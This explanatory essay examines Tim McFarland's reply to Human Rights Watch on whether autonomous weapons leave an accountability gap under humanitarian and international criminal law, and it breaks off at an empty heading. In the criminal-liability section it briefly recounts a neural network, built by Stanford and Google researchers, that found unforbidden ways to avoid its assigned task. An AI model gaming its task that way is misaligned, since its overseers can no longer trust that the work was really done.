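# Tim McFarland on whether autonomous weapons create an accountability gap

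## The claim that no one could be held responsible

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Human Rights Watch argued in *Mind the Gap* (2015) that if such a weapon killed people unlawfully, those behind it would probably all escape liability. This alleged problem, in which no person or state answers for unlawful harm caused by an autonomous weapon, is called an accountability gap. The Australian legal scholar Tim McFarland replies in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) that autonomy moves human decisions earlier but does not remove them, so people and states can still be held responsible under existing law.

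### The legal terms

The definition of an autonomous weapon system leaves room for much human choice before the weapon acts. A United Nations group of government experts on these weapons (the GGE on LAWS) drafted a similar description in its *Rolling text* (2025), and added that a system still fits it when a human operator has set the parameters of its targets.

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a conflict may fight and protects those who are not fighting. Its rule of distinction forbids attacks aimed at civilians. Its rule of proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Neither rule makes every civilian death unlawful.

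A breach can have consequences for a state, for a person, or for both. Under the rules of state responsibility, a state answers for breaches attributable to it, usually by stopping the breach and making reparation, and nobody is imprisoned. Under individual criminal responsibility, a person can be tried and punished for an international crime, such as a war crime, in a national court or in the International Criminal Court, which was created by a treaty called the Rome Statute.

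Crimes have a material element (the conduct, circumstances and results) and a mental element (the intent and knowledge the accused must have had). A gunner who shells a crowded market has committed the material element of a war crime. But if the gunner honestly believed the market was a barracks, the mental element is missing because the gunner did not intend to attack civilians. The gunner is then not guilty of that crime, though the gunner's state may still be responsible for the attack.

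### The case for a gap

Human Rights Watch published *Mind the Gap* jointly with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, with Bonnie Docherty as lead author. The report's claim covers only "fully autonomous weapons", which exclude any system whose individual strikes a human effectively reviews and can veto. It is also limited to the personal accountability of people and companies. Human Rights Watch concedes that it would be relatively easy to assign state responsibility to the state that used the weapon.

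The argument begins with the robot, because it selects the target. It could carry out the material element of a war crime, for instance by firing on a surrendering soldier, but it has no intentions and so cannot satisfy the mental element. International criminal courts try only natural persons. Even if states extended that jurisdiction to machines, a machine could neither suffer punishment nor learn from it, and in a civil suit it would have no money to pay damages. Governments accept at least the premise, since the GGE on LAWS draft places the obligations of international humanitarian law on states, parties to conflict and individuals, "not on machines". When a human soldier commits a war crime, a court can try the direct perpetrator even if no superior knew of it, whereas if a machine replaces the soldier, liability has to rest on someone less directly involved in the attack.

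The operator is the nearest candidate for responsibility. Human Rights Watch accepts that an operator who deploys the weapon in order to kill civilians commits a crime. The case is harder when the operator intends a lawful attack but the weapon launches an unlawful one that the operator did not foresee. The operator is then responsible at most for the decision to deploy, and the question is whether that decision, in the circumstances, amounted to an intention to attack indiscriminately. Human Rights Watch reaches the same result whether it treats the weapon as a subordinate soldier or as a tool. It adds that responsibility would be hard to prove, because the operator and the programmers, of whom there may be many, can blame each other.

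Civil law offers the victim little more. Human Rights Watch deals mainly with the United States because it thinks claimants who fail in such a litigation-friendly country are unlikely to succeed elsewhere. Government employees there are personally immune from most suits, so a victim would sue the armed forces instead. The government has waived part of its own immunity, but not for policy choices, wartime combat activities or claims that arise abroad. Human Rights Watch cites Iran Air Flight 655, the airliner shot down by the warship USS Vincennes. The passengers' heirs sued, but their suit failed because of the combat exception. The case is a strong example of how hard it is to sue armed forces, but it does little to show that autonomy creates a gap, because a human captain gave the order to fire.

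A commander who did not order the unlawful attack is not directly responsible for it either. That leaves command responsibility, a superior's liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control, and here Human Rights Watch finds four obstacles:

- The doctrine presupposes a subordinate's crime, mental element included, and a machine cannot commit one.
- The commander must have known of the crime or had reason to know. It is unclear whether one weapon's past mistake would put a commander on notice about that weapon alone or about every weapon with the same programming. It is equally unclear whether a failure to recognise a civilian would give warning of bad proportionality judgments.
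- The commander must have failed to prevent or punish. Nobody can punish a machine, and a weapon that attacks faster than people can react, or that has lost its communications link, leaves little chance of prevention.
- The commander must have had effective control, which the same speed and the same broken link may take away.

Because the commander's duty to stop an unlawful attack depends on knowledge, the weapon could repeat such an attack several times before any alarming information reached the commander, and until then no human would have a duty to stop it. This is probably the report's most telling point. In a civil suit, the commander would have the same protection as the operator.

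Human Rights Watch applies the same criminal analysis to programmers as to operators. A programmer who wrote the software to kill civilians would be liable, but not one who merely failed to foresee a situation. Intent is also harder to prove against a programmer, who may know less than the operator about the circumstances the weapon will meet. The same reasoning protects manufacturers in criminal law. Human Rights Watch considers civil claims against programmers and manufacturers together, and most of the obstacles it finds are in American law. Courts in the United States protect a military contractor if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon conformed to them, and the contractor did not deliberately hide a danger it knew of. Contractors also share the government's immunity for combat activities.

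Without those immunities, a victim could sue under product liability law, which makes manufacturers and sellers pay for harm that defective products cause. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's own design. Courts often infer one from a failure, as when a car's brakes stop working. They could not safely infer one from a civilian's death, because a weapon working exactly as designed may lawfully kill some civilians in an attack on a military target. A victim would also struggle to show that the design itself was defective. One test is whether the product is as safe as ordinary consumers expect, but American courts have found even cruise control too complicated for that test. Another weighs the design's risks against its benefits. The manufacturer could count the protection of friendly troops as a benefit, and the victim would have few comparable products to point to.

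States could avoid these problems by compensating victims on proof of harm alone, as some schemes do for vaccine injuries. Human Rights Watch doubts that many governments would agree to this, and says that no-fault compensation would not amount to accountability anyway.

### Why personal accountability, and why a ban

That denial depends on a view of what accountability is for. "No accountability means no deterrence of future crimes, no retribution for victims," Docherty said in the press release for Human Rights Watch (2015). On this view, punishment discourages the offender and others who are watching. It also shows victims that their rights counted, and by naming a guilty individual it keeps blame from falling on a whole people. States also have legal duties. The Fourth Geneva Convention and Additional Protocol I oblige them to prosecute grave breaches, which the report equates with war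 crimes, and human rights treaties oblige them to give victims an effective remedy. For these reasons, the concession about state responsibility does not trouble Human Rights Watch. The report cites the Nuremberg Tribunal's reasoning that men, not abstract entities, commit international crimes, and that the law can be enforced only by punishing individuals.

The appeal to deterrence is weaker than the appeal to retribution. The threat of punishment cannot deter an operator from an attack the operator could not foresee. It could influence only the earlier decision to deploy a weapon whose behaviour was uncertain, and McFarland's answer relies on human decisions of that kind.

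Human Rights Watch concludes from this gap that states should ban the development, production and use of these weapons. It rejects restricting them to places without civilians because it does not expect the restriction to hold. Defenders of cluster munitions used to describe strikes on military targets in empty desert, but even generally responsible armed forces went on to use the munitions widely in populated areas. Allowing any use would also make it possible that no one is held responsible when someone should be. The report also bases its case for a ban on the risk to civilians, human dignity and the danger of an arms race, so rebutting the accountability argument would leave much of that case intact.

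Campaigners still link accountability to control. In March, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that Human Rights Watch co-founded, told the UN experts that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons (*Statement on Box V*, 2026). In September, Human Rights Watch urged states to start negotiating a binding instrument to "govern the use" of autonomous weapons (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). That wording is broad enough to cover regulation as well as the complete ban sought in 2015.

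### The UN talks at the end of 2026

Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March that Russia and the United States held that existing law suffices, while the chair of the expert group, Robert in den Bosch, said that others wanted new rules to bridge supposed accountability gaps. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 declared that states, parties to conflict and individuals remain responsible at all times for their decisions about these weapons, because responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". It also told states to ensure individual accountability and to investigate incidents. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly likewise tied accountability to the human role in the use of force.

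The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. According to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, In den Bosch said the report included measures on responsibility and accountability. Austria complained at the meeting that important paragraphs had been deleted and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. The review conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, ABC News reported in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument, Stanciuc (2026) noted in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. For now, a court deciding who is responsible for an autonomous weapon would therefore have to work with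 existing law.

### Three meanings of "gap"

People use the word "gap" for at least three different situations, and whether existing law leaves one depends on which they mean. Neither Human Rights Watch nor McFarland makes the division below, but it makes their disagreement easier to follow.

In a *conduct gap*, the harm cannot be attributed to any human conduct. The decision to attack would come from the weapon alone. Human Rights Watch comes close to describing such a gap when it discusses a situation it considers novel, in which the entity that selects the target cannot be a defendant. But its own account of the operator includes some human conduct, since the operator deploys the weapon.

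In an *offence gap*, somebody contributed to the harm, but what they did fails the legal test for a particular crime. Examples are the operator who deployed the weapon in good faith, the commander who had no warning, and the programmer who overlooked a situation. Most of the report's criminal-law argument concerns people like these. The gunner who mistook a market for a barracks also falls into an offence gap, without any autonomous weapon, so the gap is an objection to autonomous weapons only if they widen it. Human Rights Watch argues that they do, because a machine's errors may be harder to foresee than a soldier's, and because using a machine removes the one defendant whose state of mind at the moment of attack a court could examine.

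An *enforcement gap* exists where a case is legally sound but nobody can prove it or nobody brings it. The obstacles include blame-shifting between operator and programmer, military secrecy, the cost of experts, and the immunities of governments and contractors. Most of these obstacles are older than autonomous weapons, although complex software could make cases harder to prove.

If McFarland is right that autonomy only moves human decisions, there is no conduct gap. There could still be an offence gap, depending on how each crime is defined. An enforcement gap could also remain.

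### McFarland and the limits of the book

McFarland took a degree in mechanical engineering and worked in information technology before he studied law. His University of Queensland staff profile, *Dr Tim McFarland*, also lists a degree in economics and a period in the international humanitarian law department of the Australian Red Cross. The book grew out of the doctoral thesis he completed at Melbourne Law School in 2017, and its funders included the Australian Research Council and the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research. Parts of the accountability chapter come from an article on weapon developers that he published with Tim McCormack in 2014, a year before the Human Rights Watch report. The article also has "Mind the Gap" in its title.

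McFarland's book covers the law as it stands, not proposals for changing it. It relies mainly on Additional Protocol I, which governs international armed conflicts, and where lawyers disagree about a provision, he tries to use the most commonly accepted reading. He treats autonomy as an abstract capability that any weapon might have, and assumes that the gun or missile itself is not specifically prohibited. The book is "deliberately neutral" on whether states should build autonomous weapons. Its main conclusion, according to Westphal's review, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict*, is that international humanitarian law "presents no impenetrable barriers" to their continued development and use. The seventh chapter examines accountability through an abstract case study, and more than half of its pages deal with individual criminal responsibility, where Human Rights Watch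 sees the most serious failure.

Because of these limits, the two sides are not arguing for opposite conclusions. Human Rights Watch recommends what states should do, while McFarland describes the law they already have. A government could accept his description and still support a ban because of the risk to civilians. His description also does not establish Russia's claim in Geneva that there is no convincing case for further restrictions.

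## McFarland's answer: autonomy moves human decisions but does not remove them

McFarland set out much of his answer before the book appeared, in a 2016 article for the *International Review of the Red Cross* called *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems*. He starts by describing an autonomous weapon as a computer that runs a program on sensor readings and sends instructions to a gun or missile. When he writes of such systems "making decisions", he means only that the computer starts an action according to its program, without waiting for an operator's command. Machines have no duties under international humanitarian law, and he thinks it a remote possibility that they ever will. So the legal duty to decide whether a target is military cannot fall on the weapon.

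The decision must then belong to people, and McFarland assigns it to those who define how the weapon will behave and those who choose to use it. If developers program a weapon to do something the law regulates, such as choosing a target, control of that decision and responsibility for it pass from the soldiers who used to make it to the people who develop and deploy the weapon. The soldier's relationship to the weapon changes but does not end. The argument concerns only decisions that the law regulates, so a cargo helicopter that finds its own route may raise few of these problems even if it is very sophisticated.

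### The drone and the 95% threshold

McFarland's example is a drone programmed to fire when the image from its camera matches a database with a probability above 95%. A human pilot would look at a vehicle on a screen and judge whether it was an enemy tank. Nobody looks at the vehicle when the drone is autonomous, but people chose the images in the database, set the threshold at 95%, and decided where and when to send the drone.

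The threshold shows how much judgement a line of code can contain. If the software's probabilities are accurate, a match at exactly 95% is wrong once for every nineteen times it is right. Firing then makes sense only to someone who considers a wrongful strike at most nineteen times as bad as missing a chance to hit a real target. Anyone who thought it worse would want a higher threshold. This calculation is not part of international humanitarian law, but anyone who picks a threshold has in effect picked such a ratio for every vehicle the drone encounters. The commander who launches the drone makes a further judgement about where to use it. If the developers tested the software in a desert, its probabilities may be badly wrong in a farming village full of tractors, and a commander who sends the drone there takes that risk.

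McFarland concedes that autonomy changes the decisions humans make. The decisions are more general, because people settle on a rule for a class of objects rather than the fate of one vehicle. People also make them earlier, perhaps long before the attack, and have to predict its circumstances because they cannot observe them. These changes may weaken the causal link between any one human decision and any one strike. McFarland also suggests that there may be limits to how well international humanitarian law can regulate this altered relationship between soldiers and weapons, and he acknowledges that lawyers may have to work out what counts as a "decision".

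This is a large concession. There is still human conduct behind the strike, so the conduct gap described in the previous section does not return. But a criminal court has to connect a particular defendant to a particular attack, and a general decision made two years earlier by someone who has never heard of the village is a poor basis for making that connection.

### Autonomous control as human control

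McFarland put the point more boldly in July 2018, in a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), under the heading *Autonomous control is human control*. He argued that commanders who choose between an ordinary weapon and an autonomous one are choosing between a human decision made "live" during the attack and a process that humans defined earlier and wrote into software, not between a human's decision and a machine's. The operator may still pick individual targets, or make only "broader, more policy-like decisions" and rely on the software for the rest.

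If using the software is a way of exercising human control, the attacker's legal obligations also apply to that use. People may rely on an autonomous weapon only as far as they can show that it lets them meet those obligations, and in some attacks this will require a human to stay closely involved. A commander who activates a weapon without any evidence that it does this can therefore be condemned under the law for activating it, regardless of what it hits.

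However, this argument depends heavily on what "control" means. A reader who commented on the post accepted that programmers' decisions produce the weapon's behaviour, but doubted that choosing a software architecture corresponds to judging that a particular object is a military objective. That seems right, because people can determine in advance how a weapon will behave in general without being able to direct what it does in a given street. McFarland also allows an exception when he says that human-written software determines everything the weapon does, "barring malfunctions". A weapon with a faulty sensor is outside human control even in his sense, although a person still chose to use a machine that could fail.

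In the book's seventh chapter, *Accountability* (2020), McFarland denies that autonomous weapons would create a gap serious enough to "rob the law of its normative power". This is a narrower claim than that someone will be convicted for every unlawful death. On a natural reading, law keeps its normative power as long as identifiable people still have legal duties and can be held to them. Some harm may still go unpunished, as it already does when a gunner makes an honest mistake with an ordinary weapon. McFarland could be right even if autonomous weapons made such cases more common, though enough of them would begin to count against his claim.

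### Weapons that learn

The drone is an easy case for McFarland because somebody wrote its rule. A system that learns gets its rules from data instead of from a person. Developers commonly show it many labelled images while an algorithm adjusts the system's internal numbers until its answers match the labels, which produces rules that often nobody can read.

In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, the international lawyer Paola Gaeta (2024) recounts an argument that Andreas Matthias made in 2004. Matthias argued that machines that learn by interacting with their surroundings will inevitably make mistakes while in use, and that nobody could trace those mistakes back to the developers or users. People would therefore have to give up the machines and their benefits, or accept that no one is responsible for some of the harm. Gaeta counts certain loitering munitions, which are drones that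 circle an area and then dive onto a target, among the weapons that already use such learning methods.

McFarland replies that the developers of a learning weapon still set its goal and supply the means by which it learns, so they write a procedure for arriving at rules rather than the rules themselves. He acknowledges in the *International Review* article that training is prone to error, because real situations always differ in some way from the examples. When a reader of the ICRC post asked how programmers could control what they could not anticipate, the respondent, apparently McFarland, answered that developers would have to restrict what the weapon could learn and verify the learning software like any other program. The respondent left open whether developers must foresee every change in behaviour or only keep it within acceptable limits, and granted that the answer could change the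 debate.

McFarland's reply holds up as an account of whose behaviour a learning weapon's behaviour is. Learning does not create a new legal person, and every system that learns does so because people built it to. But blaming those people also requires showing that they did something wrong. Suppose a team trains a weapon on good data, tests it thoroughly and finds no fault. If the weapon later mistakes a man on crutches for a rifleman, the team produced that behaviour in McFarland's sense, yet it is hard to say what any of them did wrong. If the tests had revealed the problem with crutches, whoever released the weapon anyway would plainly be to blame. Many real cases will probably fall between these two, with people who knew that the weapon would make some errors but not which ones. McFarland's reply identifies the people whose conduct a court should examine, but it does not settle whether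 that conduct was wrongful.

Unpredictability can also count against the people who use the weapon. Gaeta points out that a weapon with a high risk of unpredictable behaviour in choosing or striking targets could be indiscriminate, and the law prohibits indiscriminate weapons. A commander who argues that nobody could have known what the weapon would do may be admitting that it should not have been used. This argument is strongest for weapons that are consistently erratic, and much weaker for a weapon that performs well for years and then fails once in a way no test had indicated.

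### Attributing an attack to a state

A state's responsibility does not depend on finding a person to blame, so the weakened causal link matters much less here. The rules are in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The Articles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as reflecting customary law, which binds all states. Under the Articles, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

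Attribution is simple for armed forces. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, including an army, is the conduct of the state. Under Article 7, this is true even when soldiers exceed their authority or disobey instructions. McFarland also discusses Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, which makes a party to a conflict responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces" and liable to pay compensation "if the case demands". The wording comes almost unchanged from the Hague Convention of 1907. Some commentators think Article 91 covers even what soldiers do in a private capacity, because in war it is often unclear whether a soldier is acting officially.

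The victim's side also does not generally have to prove a guilty mind. The rules of state responsibility do not themselves require fault, as Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) explain in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Fault matters only if the obligation the state allegedly broke requires it. In the drone example, the strike can be treated as the state's own act whatever the launching officer believed. Attribution also does not depend on whether the officer or the colonel who approved the threshold was more to blame, since both belong to the same armed forces.

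McFarland therefore finds that autonomy would not greatly affect how this body of law operates. Gaeta goes further and calls attribution to the state "unquestionable". Berenice Boutin, a legal scholar, argued in 2023 that the most autonomous weapons do make attribution difficult. Boutin assumes that a state is responsible only where human conduct has caused the breach. If an operator controls the weapon directly, the operator's conduct connects the state to the breach. If the weapon acts by itself but an operator can override it, the relevant conduct is that of the leaders who authorised it and set its parameters. If software merely advises an operator who can hardly disregard it, the relevant conduct is that of the people who chose to adopt the software. But where nobody can intervene after launch, Boutin considers the connection to human conduct too weak, and proposes treating the weapon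 as something acting under the state's direction and control.

Gaeta finds this inconsistent. If the decision to adopt a system is enough of a link when an operator has a nominal veto, it should also be enough when there is no veto. She also denies that attribution requires causation. Roberto Ago, whose reports shaped the Commission's rules, held that a state cannot physically act, so the law has to designate people whose acts count as the state's. Their acts count when they are performing a function of the state. Soldiers who launch a weapon in an attack are performing such a function, so the weapon's inner workings are irrelevant to attribution.

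Gaeta's argument is stronger than Boutin's, and it repairs a weakness in McFarland's. He has to admit that autonomy lengthens the causal chain from decision to strike, but if attribution never depended on that chain, the admission doesn't weaken his argument about states. Gaeta's disagreement with Boutin is narrow, because Boutin also wants the state to be responsible and differs only about how to establish that responsibility. Gaeta's worry is a practical one about secrecy. Armed forces already disclose little about their attacks, and she fears that a state could add a second layer of secrecy by blaming an unlawful strike on inexplicable software instead of itself.

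### Attributable, but is it a breach?

Attribution does not make an attack unlawful. Autonomous weapons cause more trouble for the other condition, a breach, and Pacholska (2022) locates the real gap there in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*. Her example is a military base near a front line, guarded by a weapon that identifies people as threats if they are armed, close to the base and apparently hostile, for instance because they ignore warnings. One night, villagers fleeing an attack by an armed group approach the base through the fields. They carry machetes for protection and ignore the lights and audio warnings.

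Pacholska gives the story two endings. In one, the commander asks human sentries to check, the sentries confirm that the group is hostile, and the commander authorises the weapon to fire. If no other precaution was feasible, this was an honest and reasonable mistake. Pacholska thinks it is defensible to say that such a mistake does not violate the rule of distinction, and without a violation the state is not responsible. In the other ending, a fully autonomous weapon fires without asking anyone. The armed forces have then breached their duty to do everything feasible to verify the target, and the commander's decision to use the weapon is attributable to the state.

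The state is responsible when the machine acted alone but not when humans checked the target, the opposite of what the accountability gap would lead us to expect. Pacholska concludes that the gap lies in how international humanitarian law treats reasonable mistakes, and that it would exist even without artificial intelligence.

Scholars disagree about the legal premise. In Pacholska's favour, a 2005 decision by the claims commission for the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia looked for evidence that Eritrean forces had deliberately targeted civilian property or shelled indiscriminately, and did not treat the damage alone as proof of a breach. In 2017, the High Court in London described the rule as a prohibition on "intentional attacks against civilians", and Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions. Pacholska calls this support modest. Other scholars read the rule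 as objective, meaning that an attack on civilians breaches it whatever the attacker believed. Gaeta agrees with them, at least for many of the relevant rules.

Pacholska's second ending also depends on a human check being feasible and worth making. In the first ending, the sentries looked and got it wrong. If a court decided that the weapon's sensors were at least as reliable as sentries at night, it might excuse the autonomous attack as a reasonable mistake too. Autonomy would then have widened an existing accountability gap by extending it to new cases.

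Governments are similarly divided over malfunctions. Bo and colleagues report the American view that unintended harm to civilians from an accident or equipment failure "is not a violation of IHL [international humanitarian law] as such". Switzerland holds that states remain legally responsible for unlawful acts and resulting harm, including those caused by a malfunction. A state might also plead force majeure, a defence for events beyond its control. Pacholska notes that lawyers usually accept this defence for simple mechanical failures, as opposed to design failures. Gaeta doubts that a state could easily meet its strict conditions after an autonomous weapon struck the wrong target.

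Bo and colleagues find no settled standard for how reliable the weapon has to be either. A weapon that fails to identify its target 5% of the time may or may not be indiscriminate, they say, depending on the context and on how similar weapons perform. The rule of proportionality raises a different problem, because it depends on what the attacker expects, and nobody has established how far in advance a commander can make that estimate when the weapon may strike much later.

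Breaches are also difficult to trace. Commanders depend on choices that other people made earlier, and if several of those people each fell slightly short, it may be hard to say where the state failed in its duty. Some of them will work for private companies, whose conduct is attributed to the state only if the state instructed, directed or controlled them, or adopted their conduct as its own. This should matter little after an attack, because the soldiers who used the weapon are still part of the state's forces. Bo and colleagues suggest that the technology could make tracing easier in one respect, because digital logs could help investigators reconstruct who decided what.

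### Why state responsibility may not restrain anyone

McFarland finds that autonomy leaves the law of state responsibility mostly intact, but adds that this law is unlikely to be enough to restrain violations. Human Rights Watch would agree with both findings.

The other studies suggest several reasons. The Commission's Articles provide for claims by other states, usually the injured one, but not by the families of the dead. A government may have diplomatic reasons to let the matter drop. If it pursues a claim, it will need military information that its opponent keeps secret, and it will struggle to find a tribunal. The Eritrea–Ethiopia commission could rule on state responsibility for violations of international humanitarian law, a mandate Pacholska calls "exceedingly rare". More often, states compensate victims *ex gratia*, meaning without admitting legal responsibility, and no one rules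 on whether the attack was lawful.

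## Soldiers and commanders before the International Criminal Court

If states seldom answer for unlawful attacks in practice, accountability depends largely on whether courts can punish the people who carry them out. McFarland examines this through a case study of one crime in the Rome Statute, attacking civilians in an international armed conflict (Article 8(2)(b)(i)). Article 8(2)(e)(i) contains the equivalent crime for civil wars.

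### The elements of the crime

The material elements are that the accused directed an attack, that its object was a civilian population or individual civilians taking no direct part in the fighting, and that the attack was connected to an international armed conflict. The mental elements are that the accused intended those civilians to be the object of the attack and knew the facts that made the situation an armed conflict. The crime consists in directing the attack, so it doesn't require that anyone die. It covers breaches of the rule of distinction, and a separate provision deals with proportionality.

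A soldier who shoots at a farmer has plainly directed an attack, with the farmer as its object. Both points become arguable when an autonomous weapon system (AWS) selects the farmer as the target. Marta Bo, in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, cites Gaeta's doubt that a prohibited attack caused by a failure of the system counts as the user's own act. McFarland's general account suggests that if the weapon is only a computer running a program, the person who launches it is attacking with it, much as one attacks with a missile.

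The remaining question is what the object of the attack was. Suppose an operator sends the weapon after enemy trucks and it dives onto a farm truck instead. The weapon has struck civilians, but whether they were the object of the operator's attack depends largely on what the operator intended. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in the mental element.

### What Article 30 requires

Article 30 of the Statute makes intent and knowledge the default mental element. People intend their conduct if they mean to engage in it. They intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". People have knowledge of a circumstance if they are aware of it, and of a consequence if they are aware that it will normally follow.

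Carrie McDougall's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Accountability* (2019) explains how the International Criminal Court read these words in its 2014 judgment against Germain Katanga, a Congolese rebel tried over an attack on the village of Bogoro. The judges held that being aware that a consequence will occur means being virtually certain of it. They also classified the requirement that civilians be the object of the attack as part of the accused's conduct, not as a consequence. This makes the crime harder to prove, because Article 30 accepts such awareness in place of purpose only for consequences. The prosecutor has to show that the accused intentionally directed an attack, intended civilians to be its object, and knew that they were civilians. Bo therefore says the crime requires direct intent.

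Murder, which the Statute calls wilful killing in international conflicts, is somewhat easier to prove. The prosecution need only show that the accused was aware that death would occur in the ordinary course of events and knew the facts that gave the victims protected status.

McDougall reads Article 30 as excluding both recklessness and *dolus eventualis*, a similar concept from continental European law that means foreseeing possible harm and accepting the risk. The earlier tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda had recognised these lower standards. Negligence falls even further short of Article 30. Article 32 allows a defence of mistake of fact if the mistake meant the accused lacked the required state of mind.

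McFarland discusses *Katanga* and how the default mental element applies to autonomous weapons. He then recommends ways to accommodate such weapons (pp. 150–151), which suggests that he does not think the current Statute fits them perfectly.

### An invented example: the 2% risk

In a hypothetical case, an operator launches a loitering munition over a road to destroy enemy supply trucks. It dives onto a farm truck instead and kills the family inside. The versions of this case below differ only in what the operator knew.

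Suppose first that the operator has watched the road on camera and knows that the farm truck is the only vehicle there and that the software will classify it as military. This operator meets the requirements of Article 30, because someone who launches a weapon at the only target present, knowing it to be civilian, cannot plausibly claim to have been attacking something else. McDougall similarly concludes that if a programming error makes a weapon fire indiscriminately, anyone who decides to keep using it once the error is apparent probably has the state of mind required for both attacking civilians and murder.

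If thorough tests found no such error and the operator had no other reason to suspect one, the operator is not guilty, having neither intended to attack civilians nor known that the weapon would. The same is true of the gunner who honestly mistook a market for a barracks.

The disputed case is that of an operator who has read a test report giving a 2% chance that the weapon will strike a civilian vehicle on the kind of road where it is being used. On McDougall's reading of *Katanga*, the operator is not guilty, because the operator meant to hit supply trucks and 2% is far below virtual certainty. If that standard were applied strictly, the operator would also be not guilty at 20%.

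Some lawyers would set the threshold lower. Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, writes that war crimes must be committed "willfully", a term lawyers usually take to include recklessness. Michael Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, argue that Article 30 itself allows *dolus eventualis*, at least for accessories, but Zamani, in *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, reads *Katanga* as ruling this out.

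This operator might not be convicted even under a lower threshold, because recklessness means taking an unjustified risk. Choosing the weapon was safer if human pilots hit the wrong vehicle in 5% of comparable attacks, but a 2% risk is much harder to justify if they almost never do. Bo points out that statistics on human targeting errors are lacking, so a court would struggle to make the comparison. McDougall likewise doubts that, in the hardest cases, prosecutors could show that the user of a well-tested weapon had fallen below the standard of a reasonable person.

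The risk to civilians also accumulates over the launches a commander orders. If each launch independently carries a 2% risk of hitting civilians, the chance of at least one such strike is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, over a hundred launches, and 99.8% over three hundred. A commander who orders three hundred launches is therefore virtually certain that civilians will be hit, although no single operator is. A prosecutor might try to build a murder case on that certainty. Judges would probably resist, because a commander who orders a long artillery campaign knows much the same thing, and the argument would turn a great deal of ordinary warfare into murder.

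### Is the launch itself unlawful?

McFarland has argued that the decision to use the weapon already provides a basis for accountability. Before the book came out, he wrote in a passage quoted by McDougall that it is "an illegal act in itself" to attack when nobody can take sufficient precautions to ensure that only lawful targets are struck. If people do take those precautions, they have exercised control over the weapon, and this control "would bridge any accountability gap". His later *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks* describes the user's task as managing risk. The responsible person has to watch for developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of a violation, and respond to them. One danger he names is "runaway failure", where the weapon keeps malfunctioning and nobody can intervene.

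McDougall thinks the earlier argument requires perfection. Human soldiers make mistakes in hard cases, and no software test can cover every situation. McDougall therefore thinks a state could lawfully field a weapon that errs only where people would also struggle, and that such a weapon could still fail in a way nobody predicted. McDougall mentions a neural network that researchers at Stanford and Google used to turn aerial photographs into street maps and back again. The network developed ways to avoid its assigned task that nobody had prohibited. The hardest case for McFarland is thus a weapon that has passed its legal review and tests, that nobody has misprogrammed or misused, and that unlawfully kills civilians before anyone can stop it. McDougall concludes that the operator could well lack the mental element of any relevant war crime.

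This objection seems right, and McFarland's argument has another weakness as an account of criminal liability. An operator who launches without adequate precautions breaks international humanitarian law, but does not commit the crime in Article 8(2)(b)(i) if they meant to hit only supply trucks. The Statute also criminalizes the use of inherently indiscriminate weapons, but only those that states have already comprehensively prohibited and listed in an annex. No such prohibition covers autonomous weapons as a class.

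Control over a weapon also does not establish guilt. McFarland describes a duty to manage risk, but McDougall and Zamani read Article 30 as requiring near-certainty that the harm will occur. Someone who manages the risk badly without expecting civilians to die can therefore breach the duty without committing a crime before the Court, which leaves an offence gap in the sense used earlier. McFarland's argument better supports his broader claim about the law's normative power.

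### Command responsibility

Article 28 sets a lower mental threshold for prosecutors to meet. Zamani traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita, whom a military tribunal held liable for failing to prevent his troops' atrocities. The Statute keeps the elements behind Human Rights Watch's four obstacles: a crime by the commander's forces, knowledge, effective control, and a failure to prevent or punish. The knowledge element is met if a military commander should have known, in the circumstances, that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes. McDougall notes that the Statute also requires a failure to exercise proper control over the subordinates.

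Command responsibility is straightforward to apply when a human operator is guilty. A commander who learns that operators are deliberately launching munitions at farm trucks and does nothing is liable in the usual way. The doctrine is harder to apply when no operator has committed a crime, because, as Human Rights Watch objects, the machine cannot have committed one either. According to Zamani, the legal scholar Alessandra Spadaro also finds it hard to fit an autonomous weapon into a superior-subordinate relationship.

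McFarland discusses command responsibility on pages 162–164, covering Article 28(a) and the Yugoslav tribunal's *Mucić* case, a prison-camp prosecution that is a leading authority on effective control. His general account seems to lead to the same conclusion as Human Rights Watch's, since a program is no more a subordinate than a missile is. On that view, commanders who order a launch are using a weapon, and courts should judge them by what they knew when they gave the order.

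Some lawyers would extend the doctrine of command responsibility. McDougall recounts Peter Margulies's proposal for a "modest revision", under which commanders would owe "dynamic diligence" in supervising machines. They would need technical expertise and real-time monitoring, and would have to review the weapon's output frequently and set limits on time, distance and expected civilian harm. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Gerald Mako writes that the doctrine fails when applied to autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies, but he later recommends it as a key means of accountability.

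### "Digital subordinates"

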